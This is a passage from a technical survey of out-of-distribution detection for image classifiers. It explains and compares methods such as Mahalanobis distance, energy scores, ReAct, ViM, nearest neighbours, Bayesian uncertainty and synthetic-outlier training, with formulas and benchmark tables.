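Rotation prediction works for upright dogs because the dogs in every training image are upright. Doorenbos and colleagues generalise this observation by defining an *invariant* as a property that holds throughout the training data but could have been otherwise. An input is OOD if it breaks an invariant. Properties that vary within the training data are irrelevant, so if the training set contains dogs of every colour, an unusual colour does not make a dog OOD.

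Formally, let $\mathbf{f}$ be an image's feature vector. An invariant is a function $g$ that equals zero for every training image without being zero everywhere. Real data are too noisy for exact invariants, so the method looks for functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ that stay as close to zero as possible on the training data. It fixes the size of each function's gradient, since otherwise a function could shrink towards zero and satisfy the condition trivially. It also requires the gradients to be at right angles to one another, so that each invariant is new. The score is

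$$s^2(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_k \frac{g_k(\mathbf{f})^2}{e_k}$$

where $e_k$ is the average of $g_k^2$ over the training images. Suppose the dogs' colours vary widely, with $e = 4$, and their orientation hardly at all, with $e = 0.01$. A new image that deviates by one unit in each adds 0.25 to the score for its colour and 100 for its orientation.

If the functions are linear, the best choices are the principal components of the training features, and the score becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. Researchers had mostly justified this distance by assuming Gaussian features, and this result gives another reason for its success. Doorenbos and colleagues tested the explanation by using only some of the components. When they started with the directions in which training images vary least, detection was close to its best once the components covered 3% of the total variance,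 compared with more than 80% when they started with the directions of greatest variation.

### One simple detector against many

Doorenbos and colleagues then ran 73 experiments in five groups:

- **New objects.** One class of CIFAR-10, or one group of related CIFAR-100 classes, is normal, and the rest are outliers.
- **Defects.** Undamaged products are normal, and damaged ones are outliers.
- **Medical images.** Healthy or clean scans are normal, and diseased or corrupted ones are outliers.
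- **House numbers.** CIFAR-10 is normal, and SVHN supplies the outliers.
- **Style.** Photographs or infographics are normal, and the outliers come mostly from other styles, such as quick drawings.

Their preferred detector was MahaAD, which Rippel and colleagues had designed for industrial inspection. It takes features from several layers of a network already trained on ImageNet and sums the Mahalanobis distances computed at each layer, without training the network further. MSCL also starts from an ImageNet network but adapts it by contrastive learning, and CFlow fits a normalizing flow to such a network's features. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

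| Detector | New objects | Defects | Medical | House numbers | Style | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 53.8 | 82.0 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| Glow, corrected for complexity | 55.7 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 95.0 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| CFlow | 75.0 | 95.7 | 68.8 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 83.4 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 97.8 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| SSD | 83.6 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 99.6 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
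| MSCL | 96.3 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 74.4 | 84.1 |
| MahaAD | 92.4 | 91.3 | 75.7 | 94.3 | 78.6 | 86.5 |

Almost every detector did very well on some tests and poorly on others. Among the detectors shown here, SSD came first on house numbers, the kind of test it was best known for, but last on defects and second to last on changes of style. CFlow was the best at finding defects but did worse than plain Glow on house numbers, so applying a flow to features instead of pixels doesn't remove its old failure. MahaAD came first on medical images and changes of style, and had no comparably poor result in the other groups. It also took about 90 seconds to process CIFAR-10, while SSD trained for more than 12 hours.

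The comparison favours MahaAD on the CIFAR tests because its ImageNet network had learned from labelled pictures of many animals and vehicles, the same kinds of objects that CIFAR contains. SSD and the rotation method had only the normal images to learn from. MahaAD also did slightly better than any other detector in the table on the medical images, although ImageNet contains no retinal photographs or chest X-rays. But even MahaAD, at 75.7%, was not good enough to use unsupervised in a clinic.

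Defining out-of-distribution images by invariants also changes what a test should require, because fewer properties hold for every training image as the training set gains classes. A detector trained only on cats can treat anything that isn't a cat as foreign. Once the training set includes unlabelled cats, dogs, cars and trucks, an aeroplane breaks few of the remaining patterns. Doorenbos and colleagues confirmed this by adding CIFAR-10 classes to the training set one at a time. MahaAD, MSCL and a nearest-neighbour detector all became less able to flag CIFAR-100 images and a CIFAR-10 class left out of training. MahaAD still flagged house numbers and handwritten digits, which look different from CIFAR-10 images, but the other two got worse at this too.

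They conclude that CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is not a valid test for a detector trained without labels, because nothing in the unlabelled data marks a new kind of object as foreign. Yet CSI and SSD scored about 90% on it, so their features evidently capture some of what the ten classes have in common. Whether an alarm is correct depends on what the detector is for. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object needs to reject an eleventh, even if the picture would fit into an unlabelled photo collection. For that purpose, the class labels contain information that the images alone do not.

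## 2020 onward: Scores computed from a trained classifier

A post-hoc score turns a trained classifier into a detector without retraining it. The MSP was the first of these scores, which have since become the most common approach. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) describes them as often the most practical option, and the one that takes the least computation, now that models and training sets are so large. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds that the best results usually come from networks pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, so most developers couldn't repeat the training with a different method. Post-hoc scores also need no outliers, and the classifier keeps its accuracy because its weights don't change.

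### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the MSP with a score that depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

ID inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. This is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is usually close to the largest logit.

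Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one picture the logits (11, 3, 2) and another (5, −3, −4). In both cases the top logit leads the others by 8 and 9, so the MSP is the same:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}+e^{-9}} \approx 0.9995$$

The log-sum-exp is about 11 for the first picture and 5 for the second. The MSP loses this difference because its logarithm is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp, which cancels the overall level of the logits:

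$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \log\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Energy therefore helps when an outlier gives the classifier only weak evidence for any class, but slightly more for one class than for the others. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, and so smaller logits, which suggests that such outliers are common. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

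Energy also treats ambiguous ID pictures differently from MSP. A picture with logits (11, 11, 2) has an MSP of only 50%, but its energy score is 11.7, so the detector accepts it. This is right for finding outliers but unhelpful for catching the classifier's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, because training lowers the energy of the correct label. However, ordinary training doesn't directly control the energy score. Adding 100 to every logit of a picture changes its energy by 100 without changing the probabilities or the training loss. There is also no guarantee that outliers will have small logits.

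For a CIFAR-10 classifier, using energy instead of the MSP reduced the average FPR95 over six outlier datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On Textures and SVHN, the FPR95 improved but the AUROC got worse, falling from 88.5% to 85.2% on Textures. Energy was therefore better than the MSP at the usual threshold but did not always rank inputs better overall. Unlike ODIN, it worked best without a high temperature, so it has no settings to tune.

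### Fine-tuning with energy

Liu and colleagues also used energy in training, with the same kind of collected outliers as Outlier Exposure. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]\Big)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rest. The margins $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ mark where ID energies should end and outlier energies should begin. With margins of −23 and −5, an ID image with an energy of −20 is 3 too high and incurs a penalty of 9. An outlier at −7 is 2 too low and incurs a penalty of 4. Once an image is on the correct side of its margin, the penalty is zero. (The paper lists its candidate margins the other way round, with the lower values for outliers. That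 looks like a labelling error, because those values wouldn't create a gap.)

These are average FPR95s over the six outlier datasets:

| ID data | MSP | Energy | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 58.1% | 47.6% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the classification error, which fell from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. Energy beat the MSP both with and without training outliers, but adding outliers helped more than switching from the MSP to energy. Because it trains on outliers, energy fine-tuning is a supervised detector in this report's sense, whereas the plain energy score is unsupervised.

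### ReAct

The energy score fails when an outlier produces large logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found a common cause in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the units just before the last layer had similar average activations. On outliers, the averages varied much more from unit to unit, and a few were very high. A single unit with an activation of 6 and a weight of 2 for a class adds 12 to that class's logit.

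ReAct caps every activation at a limit $c$,

$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \min\big(h_i(x),\, c\big)$$

and then computes the logits and the energy from the capped values. With $c=1$, the unit in the example adds 2 to the logit instead of 12. ID images lose less because they have fewer extreme activations. Sun and colleagues set $c$ so that 90% of ID activations fall below it, and they chose that percentage using images of pure noise, so the method needs no real outliers.

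ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 31.4%, but the result depended heavily on the clipping threshold. FPR95 was 44.6% with clipping at the 99th percentile, 41.5% at the 80th, and 74.6% at the 65th, much worse than without clipping. Clipping also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a developer can avoid this by using the original features to label any image the detector accepts.

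ReAct's gain over plain energy depends on the network. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied ReAct to RepVGG, another convolutional network, and measured an AUROC of 49%, compared with 76% for plain energy. Müller and Hein later measured an average FPR95 of 99.4% for ReAct on a more accurate ResNet-50, using a different group of outliers. Plain energy was already at 95.9% on that network. Since the architecture was the same as in the original experiment, training probably affects whether outliers produce the pattern ReAct was designed to correct.

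### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to real features, which rejected the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian assumption for every class. Their alternative measures the distance from a new image to the training images themselves. It first scales every feature vector $\phi(x)$ to length one:

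$$z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}, \qquad S(x) = -\big\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \big\rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector. A $k$ above 1 makes the score depend less on a single odd training image. The team used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet.

Scaling the feature vectors is essential, and on ImageNet it cut the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. ID images tend to have longer feature vectors in these networks, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in almost the same direction. Without scaling, an ID image can therefore be further from its neighbours than an outlier is.

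The table shows FPR95s for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SUN and Places are collections of scenes.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55% | 71% | 74% | 68% | 67% |
| Energy | 56% | 59% | 65% | 54% | 58% |
| Energy with ReAct | 20% | 24% | 34% | 47% | 31% |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 99% | 98% | 56% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 69% | 78% | 11% | 55% |
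| Nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 30% | 49% | 59% | 16% | 38% |

With ordinary training, nearest neighbours did far better than energy on textures but worse on the other three datasets, so their averages were close even though they behaved very differently. The last row uses a network retrained with supervised contrastive learning, which draws images of the same class together. This makes neighbours more informative, but it loses the main convenience of a post-hoc score, which is avoiding retraining. With the same retrained network, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 63%.

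Searching more than a million stored vectors took about 10 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation, compared with 7 for the MSP. Keeping only 1% of the training images removed the extra time and raised the average FPR95 by less than one percentage point. Pasarkar and Dieng still consider the search a significant overhead compared with scores that store only a summary of each class.

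Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding this distance matches an ideal classifier built from estimated densities. They assume that outliers are equally likely wherever ID data are sparse, which is another guess at the unknown $p_{\text{out}}$.

### ViM

The results on textures suggest that features contain information the logits lack. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits for ImageNet, so the last layer must discard some of the differences between images. Wang and colleagues designed ViM (virtual-logit matching) to recover this information and combine it with the logits.

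ViM first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, 1,000 of them for a network with 2,048 features. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside these directions is its residual, with length $r(x)$. A large residual means that the features combine in a way that was rare in training. ViM turns it into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

$$f_0(x) = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average top logit on training images}}{\text{average residual on training images}}$$

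The factor $\alpha$ puts the residual on the same scale as the real logits. The outlier score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

This ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r(x) - \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, the scaled residual minus the energy score. If two pictures both have an energy score of 11 but have virtual logits of 8 and 14, the energy score can't separate them, while ViM gives them outlier probabilities of about 5% and 95%. The virtual logit resembles the logit of a "none of these" class in earlier supervised detectors, but ViM builds it from ID features instead of training it on outliers.

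Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. They collected one of the outlier datasets, OpenImage-O, themselves, and human labellers checked each of its 17,632 images. Another, ImageNet-O, contains images selected because they fool detectors. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% |
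| Residual alone | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% |

The combination beat both of its parts on every dataset. Its weakest point was iNaturalist, where the residuals were smallest and a score based only on probabilities reached 93.0%. On DeiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), ViM had the best average AUROC but a higher FPR95 than the MSP (70.0% against 66.4%).

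Li and colleagues doubt that combining scores helps in general. They added a normalised MSP to a normalised Mahalanobis score, which improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the simpler scores in their tests either. A combined score helps when its parts fail on different outliers, but feature-based and logit-based scores can both fail on an outlier whose features overlap with those of ID images.

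### Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis distance performed very poorly on the ImageNet network in the nearest-neighbour comparison, but it was among the best scores on some vision transformers. Müller and Hein traced this inconsistency to the length of the feature vectors. They found that feature lengths often varied much more, both within and between classes, than they would if the features followed a high-dimensional Gaussian.

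In SwinV2, a transformer with this problem, images with long feature vectors got high outlier scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether or not they were outliers. The detector therefore accepted many outliers with short feature vectors. The same problem explains some strange failures on black or other single-colour images, which activate few units.

Mahalanobis++ replaces $\phi(x)$ with the scaled vector $z(x)$ from the nearest-neighbour score, both when estimating the class means and covariance and when scoring a new image. It otherwise matches the version of the Mahalanobis detector that uses only the last features. The scaled features fitted a Gaussian with a shared covariance more closely. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images before scaling and none after. SSD and the nearest-neighbour score had already used scaled features, but SSD's network was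 trained with them. Müller and Hein showed that scaling also helps networks trained without it.

The comparison of scores covers 44 ImageNet networks and averages the FPR95 over five outlier datasets. The table gives the overall average and the results for four individual networks. "Augreg" refers to a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

| Score | Average of 44 networks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | SwinV2-B | ViT-B, augreg |
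|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53% | 72% | 54% | 43% | 47% |
| Energy | 53% | 96% | 47% | 36% | 34% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51% | 99% | 42% | 31% | 36% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| ViM | 42% | 53% | 72% | 36% | 27% |
| Mahalanobis | 43% | 50% | 96% | 42% | 26% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 35% | 52% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best score for 30 of the 44 networks. It improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for every network except the ResNet-50 in the table and two augreg transformers. The augreg networks' feature lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian would predict, so scaling corrected nothing and removed some useful information.

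The ranking of scores can change a lot from one network to another. ASH, which removes some activations and rescales the rest, had the best FPR95 of any score on the contrastive ResNet-50, at 41%. Its average across all 44 networks was 91%, the worst in the comparison.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

The scores described so far use a single set of weights. Another approach measures how much predictions vary between several plausible sets. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, a method now called a deep ensemble. This multiplies the computation needed for training and use by the number of networks.

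Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution over a network's weights and update it with the training data to get a posterior distribution $q(\theta)$, which gives more probability to weights $\theta$ that fit the data well. The exact posterior is too hard to compute for a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. The approximation can be applied after training, but Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the full curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, and even the usual shortcuts are hard to run in real time.

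Both approaches make it possible to divide a prediction's uncertainty in two. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training examples won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right. The mutual information $\mathcal{I}(y;\theta)$ measures epistemic uncertainty as how much the networks disagree.

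If both classifiers in a two-member cat-dog ensemble give a blurry picture a 50% chance of being a dog, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one gives a picture of an aeroplane a 99% chance of being a cat and the other gives it a 99% chance of being a dog, the average prediction is also 50%, so the total is still 0.69. But each classifier's prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the remaining 0.63 is epistemic.

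A score based on total uncertainty doesn't distinguish the blurry ID picture from the OOD picture of an aeroplane. Li and colleagues found the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes. Classifiers are uncertain about these ID photographs, and scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Many researchers therefore regard epistemic uncertainty as the principled way to detect outliers.

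### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear with more data?

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty concerns the choice of weights, not whether an input is OOD. As the amount of ID data grows without limit, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero. A classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would therefore have no epistemic uncertainty about a picture of an aeroplane, even though that picture is OOD.

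They illustrated this by training a single linear layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation to estimate the layer's posterior. As they added ID training data, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with one set of weights.

Defenders can answer that a detector only needs to rank inputs, so it doesn't matter if all the uncertainties shrink together. Bayesian linear regression is a simple case. With $n$ training examples and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance of a prediction from features $z$ is approximately

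$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, z^\top A^{-1} z$$

where $A$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the training data. A larger $n$ reduces the variance for every input by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. What remains is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from the origin instead of a class mean. The experiment with three classes doesn't rule this out, because Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged prediction. That mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so the aleatoric part increasingly dominates as the epistemic part shrinks.

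The posterior also needn't shrink in every direction. If a feature is always zero in the ID data, that data can't determine the feature's weight, however much of it there is. Networks with different weights for that feature would still give different predictions for an outlier that activates it. In practice few features are exactly constant, so these differences shrink as the training set grows.

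Park and colleagues found some indirect support for the defenders when they measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its weights change. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature was about 203 on ID images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images. Outputs for outliers therefore seem more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so even a narrow posterior could produce more disagreement about them. Their detector, FOLD, computes a curvature that takes less computation, using the features and logits of one network, instead of estimating a posterior. It improved average AUROC on standard benchmarks by 1.63% over earlier methods.

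These answers don't help when all the networks make the same mistake. Li and colleagues' earlier classifier gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and an ensemble of such classifiers could agree confidently that a dog is a cat. The practical gains over the MSP have also been modest, as Pearce and colleagues found.

### Which score wins where

No score is consistently best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores, mainly on VGG-13 (a convolutional network they trained from scratch in three ways) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its original classes, CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They divided the outliers into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of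 CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. For each test, they identified a group of leading scores that were statistically indistinguishable.

| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching mistakes on ID images | MSP and other scores based on probabilities | MSP and other scores based on probabilities |
| Near outliers | Energy, largest logit | Mixed, including ViM and Mahalanobis++ |
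| Mid outliers | Energy, distance to class prototypes or decision boundaries | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far outliers | Distance to class prototypes or decision boundaries, nearest neighbours combined with logits | Residual, ViM |

Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the leading group on these small datasets. In an additional test on ImageNet, it was the best score more often than any other, but in only 34% of cases. This agrees with Müller and Hein's results and makes Mahalanobis++ a reasonable first choice for a large ImageNet classifier, but not for every network.

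Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the differences to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and these means align with the last layer's weights. VGG-13 was much more collapsed than the transformer. Distances to class prototypes worked well when collapse was strong, while residuals and reconstruction errors worked better when it was weak. Which feature directions were useful also depended on the network. ViM and the invariants of Doorenbos and colleagues rely on directions in which ID data hardly vary, but removing such directions improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks.

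Training alone can change how the scores rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no score was best for every training method. Classification accuracy also did not reliably predict detection performance in the study. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50 training method, then fell slightly for newer methods that gained accuracy through strong regularisation.

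A newer score, Pasarkar and Dieng's Vendi Novelty Score, measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of each class's training features. It often matched or beat the best earlier methods, even with only 1% of the training data, and it takes less computation than a Mahalanobis distance. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how fragile a prediction is near a decision boundary and whether it stays consistent when the image is transformed. It had the best average AUROC of the methods compared when the inputs had been altered to deceive the classifier, but it was only competitive on standard tests. On the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* benchmark (2026), scores from the Mahalanobis family were best or nearly best for every network, yet the lowest FPR95 of any combination of network and score was 64.4%.

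The results also carry over poorly to other kinds of data. In *SABRE*'s tests on microscope images of tissue, several confidence-based scores performed worse than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance remained reliable. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the 2023 detector of that name, covers networks that predict properties of materials as numbers instead of classes. The best unsupervised score had an average AUROC of only 53%.

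A developer without outliers can't test which score works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a model to recommend a shortlist of scores from measurements of neural collapse, which require only the ID training data. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlists reduced the average gap to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. But each shortlist contained about 8 of the 22 scores, and the evaluation used whichever of them did best on the outliers. A developer would still have to choose among them. The recommendations also worked only for closely related networks. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

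## 2021 onward: Making pseudo-outliers from the training data

In tests in 2018, GAN-made outliers helped much less than real ones. The generator had to learn to generate whole images from the training data alone, and it tended to cover only part of the edge of those data. Researchers have since found two ways around this. Some make each pseudo-outlier as a feature vector, which typically has a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. Others still make images, but use a generator already trained on billions of pictures from the web.

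Both approaches count as unsupervised in this report's sense, although the second brings in a great deal of outside knowledge.

### VOS: sampling outliers as features

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis) mainly for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. They give the example of a network trained on street scenes that labels a moose as one of its known classes with high confidence. VOS works on the features of each box, or of the whole image in ordinary classification, and repeats four steps throughout training.

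VOS keeps the most recent 1,000 feature vectors of each class and uses them to fit a Gaussian for each class $k$, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The Mahalanobis detector uses the same model.

**Sample.** It draws 10,000 vectors per class from that Gaussian and keeps only those with a density below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{V}_k = \{\, v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma) \;:\; p(v \mid \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon \,\}$$

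In the experiments, $\epsilon$ was so strict that only the least likely of the 10,000 sampled vectors passed. Even that vector isn't much farther from the mean than the others, because in a 128-dimensional Gaussian most samples lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 11 from the mean, and the farthest of 10,000 lies at about 14.

VOS passes the virtual outlier $v$ through the last layer of the network to get logits, then uses them to compute the energy $E(v)$. For object detection, the energy also has a learned weight for each class, because some kinds of object are much more common than others.

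**Separate.** A small extra network $\phi$ turns the energy into a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns that number into a probability of being an outlier. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(v)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big)\big]$$

If $\phi$ gives 2, the predicted probability that the input is an outlier is 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the input is a virtual outlier and 2.13 if it is a real training example. Training minimises the usual task loss plus $\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}$, where $\beta$ is a weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}$ needs no margins, whereas energy fine-tuning on collected outliers needed two. At test time, the score is $1-\sigma(\phi(E(x)))$.

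The table gives FPR95s. PASCAL VOC contains everyday photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and BDD-100k contains street scenes with ten. The team removed pictures of known classes from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs.

| Training data and outliers | MSP | Energy | GAN-made outliers | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, COCO | 71% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| BDD-100k, COCO | 81% | 60% | 57% | 44% |
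| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet), average of six | 51% | 33% | 37% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (DenseNet), average of six | 49% | 27% | 84% | 22% |

VOS beat plain energy in every row, and the WideResNet classifier's accuracy barely changed (94.8% before, 94.7% after). Du and colleagues also tried putting the virtual outliers into an extra class, which raised the FPR95 on PASCAL VOC from 48% to 65%. This is further evidence against the extra class, this time with outliers close to the data.

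### NPOS: dropping the Gaussian

VOS relies on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. If the features of one class form a crescent, a Gaussian fitted to them also covers the hollow and may even peak there, so VOS will hardly ever place an outlier in the hollow. Sun and colleagues had already found, in their work on nearest neighbours, that real features failed a statistical test for this assumption.

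Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, therefore used nearest neighbours to find the edge of the training data. Their method, NPOS, measures the distance $d_k$ from each scaled training vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, as Sun and colleagues' score does for new images. It treats the vectors with the largest distances as the boundary, because the data are sparse there. Around each boundary vector $z_i$, it draws several candidates from a small round Gaussian, $v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$, and keeps the one with the largest $d_k$. In the crescent example, some of the kept candidates would fall in the hollow. A small network then learns to separate the kept candidates from real features.

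NPOS also changes the classification loss, so that the features of each class gather tightly around one vector. Tao and colleagues tested the two changes separately by fine-tuning CLIP to recognise 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). These are average FPR95s over four outlier datasets:

| Source of outliers | Ordinary classification loss | Loss that tightens the classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
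| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

With the ordinary loss, VOS did no better than the plain energy score (19.3%), and NPOS did no better than a plain nearest-neighbour score (17.9%). The large gain came from combining pseudo-outliers with a loss that makes classes compact, presumably because the edge of a compact class is easier to find.

NPOS had a much smaller advantage over VOS with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its average FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS with the same loss, but their AUROCs were equal at 91.2%. NPOS was clearly worse on both collections of scenes. It needs little extra computation. Fine-tuning on 100 classes took 30.8 minutes, compared with 30.0 for VOS.

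### Dream-OOD: decoding outliers into pictures

Nobody can look at a feature vector and judge whether it is a sensible outlier. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted outliers that people could inspect, so in *Dream the Impossible* they made them with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on 5 billion captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion converts a text prompt into vectors and then generates an image to match them. But a developer can't write prompts for things at the edge of the training data without knowing what they look like.

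Their method, Dream-OOD, finds the vectors without writing a prompt. It first trains an image network so that the features $z$ of each picture line up with the generator's own vector $\mathcal{T}(y)$ for the name of its class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is a temperature. Pictures of jellyfish now cluster around the vector for "jellyfish". Dream-OOD then samples new vectors at the edge of the cluster, as NPOS does, and puts one in place of the class name when it runs the generator. The result might be something translucent and tentacled that is no longer quite a jellyfish. A classifier trains on 1,000 such images per class with the same kind of loss as VOS.

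Simpler ways to use the generator worked less well. One was to ask for pictures of the 900 ImageNet classes outside the classifier's 100, which gave an average AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD and 89.5% for plain energy with no outliers. This is surprising because varied real outliers work well. In another experiment, Du and colleagues noticed that images from plain prompts tend to show one centred object and don't look much like ImageNet photographs. The network may have learned to spot this style instead of the unfamiliar classes.

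Dream-OOD's main drawback is its computing time. On ImageNet-100, training took about 8.2 hours for both an ordinary classifier and VOS. Dream-OOD took nearly 27 hours: 8.2 to align the features, 10.1 to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 to train the classifier.

### FodFoM: captions and blurred objects

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, combined four pretrained models to make two kinds of image. For the first kind, a captioning model describes each training picture, and the method adds the class name to the caption. CLIP's text encoder converts the result into a vector $t$. FodFoM takes the 20% or 30% of vectors that are least like the class average $\mu$ and moves each one slightly further out:

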